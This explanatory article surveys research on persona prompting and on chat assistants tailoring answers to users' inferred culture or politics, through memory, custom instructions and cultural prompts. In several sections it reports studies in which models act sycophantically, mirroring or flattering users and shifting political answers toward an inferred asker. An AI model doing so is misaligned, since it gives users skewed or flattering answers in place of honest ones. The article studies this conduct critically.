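# Persona prompting and the risks of tailoring chat assistants to users' cultural or ideological perspectives

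## What is persona prompting, and how does a chatbot learn who its user is?

Persona prompting means giving a language model text that describes an identity so that its answers fit that identity. This text, called a persona prompt, may describe someone the model should play ("You are a conservative voter") or the person talking to it ("I am a conservative voter"). Researchers use persona prompts to simulate survey respondents and to probe models for bias. Users of chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini supply similar information, without thinking of it as a prompt, when they fill in a settings box or mention their job. The companies have also built features that gather this information so users don't have to enter it themselves. Tailoring is any change in an answer that results from what the system knows or assumes about the user.

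Much tailoring is uncontroversial. If an assistant has a note that its user eats no meat, it can leave steakhouses out of its restaurant suggestions. Tailoring is harder when the question involves religion, family duty or politics. People in different countries and parties disagree about these, and an assistant that adapts its answer may be respecting the user's outlook or just repeating it back. Critics worry that such an assistant flatters users, manipulates them, and leaves different groups with different facts.

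### How a sentence about the user changes the answer

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time. It uses all the text in its context to compute a probability for each possible next piece. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model receives a chat as a single document. The document usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions and background text that the company or developer supplies and the user rarely sees. The messages so far come next, and the model continues from there.

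A sentence about the user can therefore change the model's answer without any special mechanism. Without information about the user, the model draws its default answer from P(answer | question), the probability of each answer given the question. When a description is added, it draws from P(answer | question, description). The two distributions differ wherever the training text linked people of that description with particular views, habits or ways of talking. Models learn these social and cultural associations from web text during ordinary training, as *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) points out.

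In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) measured how chat models infer a user's identity from conversation. They built 14,000 artificial conversations in which a simulated user asks three small open models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing friends. At set points they inserted an unfinished sentence, "I think the gender of this user is", and checked which continuation the model rated most probable. They did the same for age, race and social class. Even when the user had not stated an identity, mentioning stereotyped hobbies and foods shifted the probabilities towards the matching group. For some groups, this happened even when the user had explicitly stated a different identity. In one conversation, a user says he is a man and then discusses clothing design, after which the model rates him as more likely to be a woman.

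How much a persona description changes a model's output depends on the model and the trait. Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, had three models label social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech while playing one of 21 personas, each defined by a single trait. They measured agreement between personas in the same category on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.81 or higher in every category, so its labels hardly depended on the persona. Mistral-Medium scored at least 0.83 for age, race, religion, gender, education and loneliness, but only 0.57 for political view. Qwen3-32B's personas generally disagreed more, and political view was again among the categories where they disagreed most.

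Before releasing a text predictor, companies train it further on human preferences. People compare alternative answers to the same request, and the training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. This makes models far more useful, but it also encourages answers that please the user. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or mirroring the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), a journalist's survey of recent research, cites a paper in *Science* whose participants rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use those models again. If raters in training share that preference, training on their choices will reinforce sycophancy.

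### Playing a person, answering a person, predicting a person

Decent people differ on whether an ageing grandparent should live with the family. Someone who wants an Indian perspective on the question can ask a model in at least three ways, which the research literature often conflates. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) aims to distinguish them, and its wording makes the difference easy to see.

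A user who writes "Answer as if you are from India" is asking the model to play someone from India. This is called a model persona because the identity belongs to the model. The model replies in the first person, and the test of its reply is whether real people from India would recognise themselves in it.

A user who writes "I am from India" before asking a question gives the model a user persona, even though she hasn't asked it to play a role or adapt to her. She presumably wants a good answer. A sensible reply might include what home care costs where she lives, or a question about whether the flat has stairs. It might also rest on the unstated assumption that she favours the joint family because many Indians do, though she may not.

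"How do you think someone from India would answer?" is a forecasting prompt. The model has to predict that person's answer, without role-playing as them or treating the user as Indian. It can do this without endorsing that answer, and researchers can check the prediction against survey data.

For a plain factual question, the wording should make no difference. Wedgwood and colleagues give the example of a 20-year-old American woman and the legal driving age: she is old enough to drive whether the model plays her, answers her or is asked about her. On value questions, the three wordings produce measurably different answers. They also fail in different ways. A forecast succeeds if it matches the Indian survey average, but advice that matches it may be poor for the particular woman who asked, whose grandmother cannot manage stairs and does not want to move.

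Much of the academic work on persona prompts concerns model personas, while the worries about chat assistants concern user personas. The difference matters because we can't infer how a model treats conservative users from how well it plays a conservative. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of environmental attitudes in language models, tests both kinds of persona, using "You are a/n" followed by an identity for the model and "I am a/n" for the user. It treats model personas as a deliberate strategy and user personas as something users can trigger by accident, through their settings or a product's memory.

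Smaller differences in wording also matter, so two studies can describe the same woman to the same model and get different results. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers and found that researchers assign a role in three main formats: directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or as a mock interview in which the respondent has already stated her gender or race. Researchers convey the identity with an explicit label, a form-like list of categories, or a name alone, such as "Ms. Garcia". In the team's tests on five open models, the interview format and the name alone led to less stereotyped portraits than the explicit label did.

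### The channels

In a laboratory the researcher writes the identity into the prompt. In a product it arrives by several routes.

Custom instructions are the most open way for a chatbot to learn about its user. In a settings box, users describe themselves and how they want the assistant to respond, and ChatGPT then applies the text to every conversation. Memory does something similar with much less effort from the user, by storing or summarising past conversations and feeding them into later ones.

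A chatbot can also learn about its user from account details and connected services. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists possible sources including past chats, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT may also use the name on the account. Lutz and colleagues' experiments suggest that a surname alone can signal ethnicity and a title can signal gender. Location matters for local recommendations. Remembered details can also shape the web searches ChatGPT runs before it answers, so tailoring may begin with the choice of pages it reads.

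The language of a question is another possible cue about the user. Someone who asks about grandparents in Arabic has not said where she is from or what she believes, and Wedgwood and colleagues raise as an open question whether the answer should differ from the one given in English. In their tests, translating the survey question changed the answers of all four models, though by less than naming a country did.

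Lastly, a chatbot can infer who its user is from passing remarks. A user who asks for help wording a note to her pastor, or who complains about the night shift, reveals something about herself even if she doesn't mean to. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* tested whether two models could guess people's politics from their posts on the forums Debate.org and Reddit. The models could do so from both political threads and general discussion, and did better when the subject was closely related to politics or attracted the same people as political threads.

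Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested the same thing in a real product. They gave ChatGPT opinions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination without naming a party, then asked eight questions on other subjects in fresh chats. Answers for the persona with Republican-sounding opinions used words like "economy" and "local" more often, while those for the opposite persona used more words like "democracy" and "global". The effect appeared whether ChatGPT received the opinions through custom instructions or memory. The study was small, tested only one model and relied on the researchers' own reading of the answers, so it is better evidence that the inference happens than of how large the effect is.

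A chatbot may have too little information to infer a user's views. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot was asked to infer people's political views from their own earlier chats, and those people rated the guesses. In one reply, the chatbot declined to guess, saying that the person had never mentioned a political topic. But a refusal doesn't always mean that a model has picked up nothing, so asking a chatbot what it knows about you is a weak test. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that some of their models would not state a user's group when asked directly, even though measurements of the models' internal state showed that the information was still there.

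### How memory turns chats into a profile

The model itself does not change when a user talks to it. A memory feature keeps text outside the model and later puts some of it back into the context. The system picks out something from a conversation and stores it, often as a short statement in the third person ("User wants to focus on improving self-regulation"). When the user asks a new question, the system selects what looks relevant and adds it to the model's context. Together, the stored statements form a user profile, a short description of the user. For the model, this is hardly different from the user opening with "I am from India", except that the user did not write the sentence and may not know it is there.

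ChatGPT's memory has gone through three stages, according to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*. In April 2024 OpenAI introduced saved memories, a list of notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, mostly in response to strong cues such as a request to remember a trip. A year later it added a background process, called dreaming, that collects what seems useful from past chats without being asked. The 2026 release bases the whole system on that process. It also updates old entries as time passes, so in August "You're going to Singapore in July" is rewritten to say that the trip has happened. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a generic checklist, but with memory it names the user's camera, housing and flash units and recommends a part that fits.

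Users can read and correct a summary of all this. According to OpenAI's help page, the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary, and the list of sources under a reply may not show every factor that shaped the reply.

Anthropic treats cultural and political details differently. Claude saves individual topics while the user chats, and this feature is on by default for individual subscribers. But Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity among the subjects that Claude does not store unless the user switches on a separate setting. With that setting on, the user sees a notice each time Claude saves something on these subjects. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, which announced the design in August 2026,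 explained that some people want Claude to remember things that others consider sensitive, and gave the example of a gluten allergy and a week's recipes. The restriction applies only to storage, so if a user mentions her political party during a chat, it is still in the context of that chat.

Google draws on the largest pool of material. Its Personal Intelligence feature connects Gemini to a user's Gmail, photos, YouTube history, searches and past chats if the user turns the connections on (Venkatachary, 2026, *Building Personal Intelligence*). All that data would not fit even in a context of a million tokens (the word-pieces in which models read text), so the system searches it for each request and adds the relevant pieces to the model's working context. Venkatachary describes several ways this can go wrong. After finding an email about a user's employment, Gemini may anchor its answers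 on the fact that she is a software engineer. It may plan a tour of coffee shops for a coffee lover who asks for a trip to Australia. It may also assume that someone who bought heavy metal tickets for his brother's birthday is a fan himself. Gemini could misinterpret a political donation or the purchase of a religious book in the same way.

Users appear to write very little of their profiles themselves. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a paper for the ACM Web Conference, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe and the United States, who obtained their records under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them. The records contained 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of the 80 people. The researchers searched the message before each entry for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory", and found such a phrase in 84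 cases. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without any command they could detect. A keyword search will miss an unusually worded request, but it would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion that ChatGPT creates most entries unprompted.

Of the entries, 28% contained personal data, which under the GDPR includes something as ordinary as a name. Only 7% contained what the GDPR calls special-category data, meaning sensitive information such as health, religion and political opinion. CJR mistakenly reported the 28% figure as the share containing sensitive information. The lower figure is still not reassuring, because those entries were spread across 54% of the participants, and OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked.

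Both percentages are also less reliable than they look, because Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, do the sorting. Researchers use the term "LLM judge" for a language model that scores or classifies text, usually other models' answers, when there is too much for people to read. On a sample of 100 entries, the judge agreed with the human annotators 74% of the time on average, while the two humans agreed with each other 88% of the time.

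Another of their results may matter more for tailoring. About 52% of the entries recorded something about the user's state of mind, and here the judge and the humans agreed far better, at 93%. Most of these were desires and goals. About one in nine recorded a belief, a category in which the researchers include a person's values. The judge rated 77% of the entries as directly stated by the user or a fair paraphrase. One exception was "User likes Nirvana", a reasonable but unconfirmed guess recorded after a user asked for bands like Nirvana.

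Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale with users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of 7,051 entries from 766 people, 95% were saved without a user command, even though the search for commands allowed for misspellings and covered Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu as well as English. The result therefore does not seem to be specific to Western users. However, both studies looked at the older saved memories. Under dreaming, it matters much less who started an entry, because the system is designed to write entries without being asked.

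Neither study shows how often a stored fact changes an answer. OpenAI states that ChatGPT looks for personal context only when it is likely to improve the response, and a note about someone's politics may sit unused through a hundred questions about spreadsheets. Nor is it easy to predict what will get in. When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tried to plant their four opinions in the 2024-style memory, typing the statements ten times over stored nothing. Eight messages of discussion about abortion finally produced a full paragraph on the user's views, after which ChatGPT saved a single sentence in favour of diversity programmes at once. (Outsiders can plant entries as well, a practice known as memory poisoning.)

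### What tailoring can alter

Suppose the woman who asked about her grandmother has a profile that mentions a church and a large family. The chatbot may answer her in a warmer or more formal tone than its default. It may also use a parish visiting group as an example where it would give another user a home-care agency. Few people object to these changes in tone or examples. Most of the dispute is about the other three things that can change: emphasis, opinion and fact.

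Emphasis is the hardest to pin down, because two answers may stress different things even if every sentence in both is true. A user who sees only her own answer also has nothing to compare it with. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a dilemma in which an aunt is wearing herself out caring for a grandmother on chemotherapy and wants no fuss, while a cousin wonders whether to propose a rota and a paid aide. One reply puts the grandmother's health above keeping the peace. Another could focus on the aunt's pride and the family's trust without disputing any fact in the first. Participants rated on a six-point scale how strongly a reply stressed each of several values, so emphasis can at least be measured.

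A chatbot's opinion changes when its recommendation changes. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) includes a test question from an eldest child who has a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home, and whose relatives say it is a duty to stay. The question ends "What should I do?" If a model tells one user to go and another in the same circumstances to stay, it has taken different sides. Whether this respects two cultures or fails to give either user honest advice depends on what one thinks an assistant is for.

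Some factual answers should vary with the user. A 16-year-old can legally drive in some countries but not others, so an assistant that knows where the user lives should answer accordingly. But the safety of a vaccine does not depend on who is asking, nor does whether old people who move in with relatives have fewer falls. If an assistant's claims about such things change with the user's religion or political party, at least one user is getting a wrong answer.

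## Why tailor an assistant to a culture or political outlook?

An assistant that gives everyone the same answer to a contested question will suit some users better than others, and most of the case for tailoring starts from this problem.

### No default is neutral

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is an early quantitative study of this complaint. The researchers gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, had asked Americans on subjects from abortion to automation. They didn't tell the models who was asking, and they recorded the probability each model assigned to each option. They then scored how closely these probabilities matched the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for how far apart the options are. If everyone in a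 group says "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" scores higher than one that answers "not at all".

On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Training on human feedback moved the models further from the public and towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. OpenAI's davinci, which had no such training, scored 0.77 for agreement with both very conservative and very liberal Americans. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.66 with the very conservative and 0.71 with the very liberal. Every model poorly matched the views of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Even the generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion.

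Those models are long obsolete, but tests in 2026 mostly find that newer ones lean the same way. Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Washington Post, 2026) put more than two dozen political questions to six models, with personalisation off and answers limited to 30 words. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models with role-played scenarios instead of direct questions. Seven leaned left, and the eighth, Grok, averaged slightly right of centre but varied too much for the difference to be significant.

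These percentages need careful interpretation because thirty words leave little room for a second side, and OpenAI and Google both told Schaul that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The Decoder adds that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus, so a more balanced score is not always more accurate. Results also depend on the task. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined text that six models wrote on 107 issues in the Swedish election. GPT, which had looked the most partisan in Schaul's test, wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of them. Grok was the most likely to write in favour of whatever proposition it was given.

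A more basic problem is that the default may already be tailored. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that all six models it tested leaned left on three standard questionnaires. On 500 strongly partisan Pew questions, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. That fell to 14–43% when the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view". Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no identity given, the models picked the option Democrats favour 75% of the time, and when asked to describe the likely asker, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. The researchers acknowledge that a model's reports about itself are weak evidence of what drives its answers. But if they are right that the models adapt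 to the likely asker, the default is an answer to an imagined academic. That would support the claim that no default is neutral, but weaken the idea that each model has fixed politics that tailoring could correct.

A political slant in a summary may shift readers' opinions even when the facts are accurate. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, written with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no requested slant. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).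 The average was 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia, 3.57 for readers of the default AI summaries, 3.67 for readers of the liberal ones and 3.36 for readers of the conservative ones.

The effect of a tenth of a point is small, and the default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when the researchers analysed each group separately. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell said that the team had chosen little-known events, and that famous ones such as the September 11 attacks would probably have shown no effect. He also suggested that small effects might add up over many uses, but nobody has yet shown this.

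Even if a model's lean is harmful, the developer could correct the default instead of tailoring answers to each user. Gemini's results suggest that a model can present both sides without knowing anything about the user, and people seem to like that. In the earlier study that supplied Schaul's questions, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford showed chatbot answers to 10,000 Americans, who preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party. Many scholars object that a middle position is still a position and tends to favour whichever side is stronger. In presenting both sides, Gemini also offered an argument for the United States conquering new territory, which no other model did. Perfect neutrality is impossible, but some defaults are less one-sided than others, so developers still have reason to aim for balance.

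The history experiment is also evidence against tailoring. The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on readers who were already conservative. An assistant that used a conservative framing for those readers would have moved them further from the centre than the default did.

### One set of answers for everyone

When hundreds of millions of people consult the same few models, those models' tendencies spread into public life. People's views may grow more uniform, which is a worry even if the shared answers are sensible.

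In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a project led from Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the range of people's preferences with the range of models' answers. They wrote 60 everyday chatbot requests, such as for help with writing or travel. For most of these, they prepared three replies that differed along one of two dimensions from research on world values. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy. Two of the replies sat at opposite ends and the third was balanced. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 requests and chose among the three prepared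 replies and an ordinary one from Meta's Llama model.

In every country, people's choices varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and used an LLM judge to score the replies on the same scales. All 21 models' English replies fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of people's scores. Replies in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way but less strongly, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

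Training can lock this in. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about healing taking time. But raters can choose only among the replies a model has produced. If all of these are secular, a religious rater can't express her preference, so it never enters the data. In the experiments, when a model generated four replies separately, as is usual, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time.

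The models could produce the missing replies if prompted. When the researchers asked a single model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", 60% of the sets included a traditional reply. They then trained models towards each end of the two dimensions. The judge preferred the retrained model to the original only slightly more often than chance when the researchers used ordinary sets of replies, but about 70–90% of the time when they used the varied sets.

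The team used this method to build a public dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the opening turn of a conversation, annotators chose among three replies written to differ and one ordinary Llama reply. They then wrote their own messages for up to three more turns. At least ten people judged the same replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

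The 41% figure is easy to overinterpret because the main analysis excludes every case in which a participant preferred the ordinary Llama reply, so it doesn't measure how many people were happy with the default. People's scores also clustered around "balanced" in each country, which suggests that a more balanced default would serve many of them well.

Tailoring may also create its own kind of uniformity. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), a review of what personalised models might do, takes this concern from research on recommender systems. A system that learns from a user's past choices keeps offering more of the same, and if it fills gaps with data from similar users, it makes the user more like them. The religious mourner might get replies that draw on her faith but never see any other kind.

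Another way to get variety is to have more assistants. Gordon (2026), in *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice*, describes a Cantonese model that the Hong Kong company Votee AI trained for about $250,000, and projects in Indonesian, Korean and Arabic. These projects are only partial evidence of demand for different values. Gordon reports that European governments mainly want to keep personal data at home, much of Asia and the Middle East wants a local industry, and smaller economies fear a foreign supplier could cut them off.

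### Respect for the user's values

Even if a developer produced a balanced default, a user might still reasonably want help that starts from her own commitments. *Personalisation within bounds* gives the example of WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that, when asked what a wedding looks like, described mainly Western and American customs. Someone planning a Nigerian wedding doesn't need a balanced survey of the world's ceremonies, and shouldn't have to correct the assistant at every step.

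Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has long applied this thinking to politics. In 2023, Schaul reports, he said the company would try to make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible, but that the solution was personalisation because people mean different things by "neutral". In August 2025, CJR quotes him as saying that the product should have "a fairly center-of-the-road, middle stance" and that users should then be able to "push it pretty far". He said users who ask for "super woke" should get it, and if a user wants the product to be conservative, "it should reflect you".

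This is appealing when adults say what they want and get it, as Altman describes. Few people would want a bookshop to refuse to sell them a conservative magazine. But assistants often tailor their answers without being asked. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote most memory entries without a request, and an assistant may also guess a user's politics from her chats. *Personalisation within bounds* treats autonomy as a benefit only where there are sufficient protections on how a system collects personal data. Altman's remark also doesn't specify what should change. An assistant could explain a conservative case sympathetically, recommend conservative policies, or tell conservatives only the facts they like. Respect for a user's values justifies the first much more easily than the last.

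### Three ways to serve people who disagree

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people with differing values, rather than to match one averaged set of preferences. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that ordinary training on human feedback treats disagreement between raters as noise. They define three alternatives, which give quite different answers to a question such as "Should the death penalty be abolished?"

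An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies the public considers acceptable. Asked about the death penalty, the model might present the view that some murders deserve death, the risk of executing an innocent person, and the view that the state should never kill, without choosing between them. Deciding which answers are reasonable is difficult. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Read literally, the second condition could let in a popular falsehood. They warn about false balance and suggest that a model could also state how much support or certainty each answer has.

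A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. For example, it argues for keeping the death penalty when a user asks for the view of a conservative who believes in retribution, and for abolishing it when she asks for a pacifist's view. Somebody must decide which perspectives are off limits, and a perspective as broad as "conservative" can hide differences among the people it is meant to represent.

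A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 55% of a country's adults wanted to keep the death penalty, the model would favour keeping it in about 55% of conversations. This is useful for simulating a survey, but each user would get an answer decided by something close to a coin toss. The model also needs a population to copy, and there is no obvious choice for a chatbot with users all over the world.

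*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, places both cultural alignment and personalisation under steerable pluralism, so the case for tailoring must be a case for steering in particular. The first two arguments do not establish this, because an Overton-pluralistic model addresses a one-sided default or a shrinking range of views without a user profile. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to answer like this. Only the argument from respect requires the assistant to know whom it is serving, and it also depends on steering working. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues found that telling models to answer as a member of a group brought them only modestly closer to that group's views.

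### What people and societies stand to gain or lose

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, accept much of the case for tailoring. They note that developers have typically tuned models on feedback from fewer than 100 people, which they call the "tyranny of the crowdworker". But they pair each benefit with a risk, because the same feature often produces both.

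For individual users, the benefits of tailoring include faster and more useful answers, respect for their values, more control over the technology and a sense of companionship. But an assistant that adapts to users' values may also reinforce their biases, and one that relies on guesses about them may take away their control by putting them in a category they never chose. Users can also become dependent on a very useful assistant or reveal too much to a companionable one. Tailoring also takes effort, and the people whom the default assistant serves worst may have to do the most.

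Kirk and colleagues hope society will benefit from assistants that understand dialects and disabilities, represent more outlooks and give more people a say in how models behave. The risks they list include unequal access, political polarisation and malicious uses such as targeted manipulation. These are all possibilities, and they do not rank them by likelihood or severity. Much of the support for the polarisation risk comes from research on social media, where people mostly read other people's posts. A chatbot writes its answer for one reader, so the comparison could understate or overstate the danger.

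They propose allowing personalisation within limits at three levels. The law rules out some content for everyone, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company decides what else to exclude. Users can then adapt whatever remains. One company might let its model adopt far-left or far-right values while another permits only centrist ones, so how far users could adapt an assistant would depend on which company provided it.

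## Does naming a country bring answers closer to its people's views?

An assistant needs some information about a user's values to respect them. The simplest way to provide it is cultural prompting, which means naming a country or culture in the prompt so that answers fit the values common there. Researchers have mostly tested this with questions from international opinion surveys, checking whether naming a country moves a model's answers closer to those given by people there. It often does, but the size of the shift depends on the country, the topic and the wording, and sometimes the answers move further away.

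### The survey as a yardstick

Studies of this question most often use the World Values Survey, an academic project that asks people around the world the same multiple-choice questions. Its seventh wave surveyed 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). The questions include how important God is in respondents' lives and whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. To test a model, researchers ask it the same questions, with and without naming a country, and compare its answers with the share of people in that country who chose each option.

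The survey is useful because it has nationally representative samples, its fixed options are easy to score, and its answers come from people in the country rather than from a researcher's idea of the culture. Some studies instead use Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which has 24 questions and scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy.

### The first tests

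*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested an Anthropic model on 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's global surveys. Like Santurkar and colleagues, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for each option with people's answers, but they did so for each country. By default, the model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the researchers added the prompt "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?", the model's answers overall most closely resembled those of people in the named country.

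Naming a country could still make the model's answer to an individual question less accurate. In response to one survey question, about 31% of Russians and about 31% of Americans said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when the prompt named Russia, so it went from underestimating the Russian share by 30 percentage points to overestimating it by 43. The model's explanation cited traditional Russian family values and Orthodox morality, although 42% of Russians had called such sex acceptable. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned superficial associations between countries and values.

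A country's average also doesn't show how individuals differ, so *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) tested whether models could reproduce individual answers. The researchers matched 303 Egyptian profiles from the World Values Survey with 303 American ones of the same sex, age, class, education and marital status. Four models, prompted with six personal details, answered 30 questions as each person. The researchers left out any question that a matched pair had answered identically, because it couldn't show whether a model could tell the two countries apart. On the rest, the models gave the person's exact answer 27% of the time for Egyptians and 34% for Americans.

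The broadest of the early tests is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), expanded in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. They used the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which turns answers to ten survey questions into two coordinates. These run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression, the same dimensions as in Zhang and colleagues' study. The researchers placed 107 countries and territories and five OpenAI models on the map, then measured the straight-line distance between each model and each country or territory.

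Without a country in the prompt, all five models gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were at a distance of 0.20 from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. The cultural prompt began "You are an average human being born in [country] and living in [country]", which gave the model a persona without describing the user. It cut GPT-4o's average distance from a country's answers from 2.42 to 1.57, which is still about as far as its default answers are from Uruguay's.

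Cultural prompting brought answers closer to people's views for 71% of countries with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4-turbo. Across the five models, it failed to help or made the match worse for 19–29% of countries. With GPT-4o, the distance between the model's answers and the population's views fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan, but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland.

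The share of countries for which a model's answers improve is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. GPT-3's answers moved closer to those of people in 80% of countries, but the average distance fell only from 2.39 to 2.11. The map also reduces answers to two coordinates, so a model can match a country's position despite errors on individual questions, if those errors cancel out.

Occupational personas don't move answers as far as country personas do. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, used the same map but replaced the country with one of 234 occupations, such as accountant or nurse. The answers of five open models varied with the job and were, for example, more secular for auditors and more traditional for theologians. But nearly all stayed in or near the Western part of the map. If user personas work similarly,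 someone who mentions only her job may get answers suited to a Western nurse or accountant.

A close match can also be accidental. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked ten American and Chinese models to play an average person from each of 20 countries. The models' answers to Hofstede's survey bunched near the middle for all 20. India appeared to be the best matched only because Indians' real scores are close to the world average. The researchers therefore divided each country's distance from the average by the models' error. A score below 1 means that guessing the world average would have been more accurate than the models, and 15 of the 20 countries scored below 1. The United States scored highest at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13, and Bangladesh was last at 0.59. The Chinese models also matched American values better than Chinese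 values.

### The same country, four prompts

These studies used different prompts, so their results are hard to compare. Durmus and colleagues asked the model for a forecast, while the others asked it to play someone. None tested what happens when a user mentions where she is from. Wedgwood and colleagues tested their three ways of naming a country, described earlier, on the same questions.

They gave 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used 13 pairings of a language with a country, such as Arabic with Egypt and Spanish with Mexico. Each question had four versions, one translated with no country named and one for each of the three wordings. In all four, the model had to pick from the listed options.

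Their main measure is directional alignment, which is how much closer a prompt brings the model's answer to the survey answers of the group named:

directional alignment = d(baseline, humans) − d(response, humans)

The baseline is the model's answer to the English question with no country named, and the response is its answer to the prompt being tested. The distance between the model's answer and people's answers is d, which ranges from 0 to 1. The result is positive if the prompt brought the model's answer closer to people's and negative if it moved it further away. When the options have an order, d is the average number of steps between the model's answer and people's, divided by the largest possible number of steps (a normalised Wasserstein distance). When they have no order, d is the share of people who chose a different option from the model.

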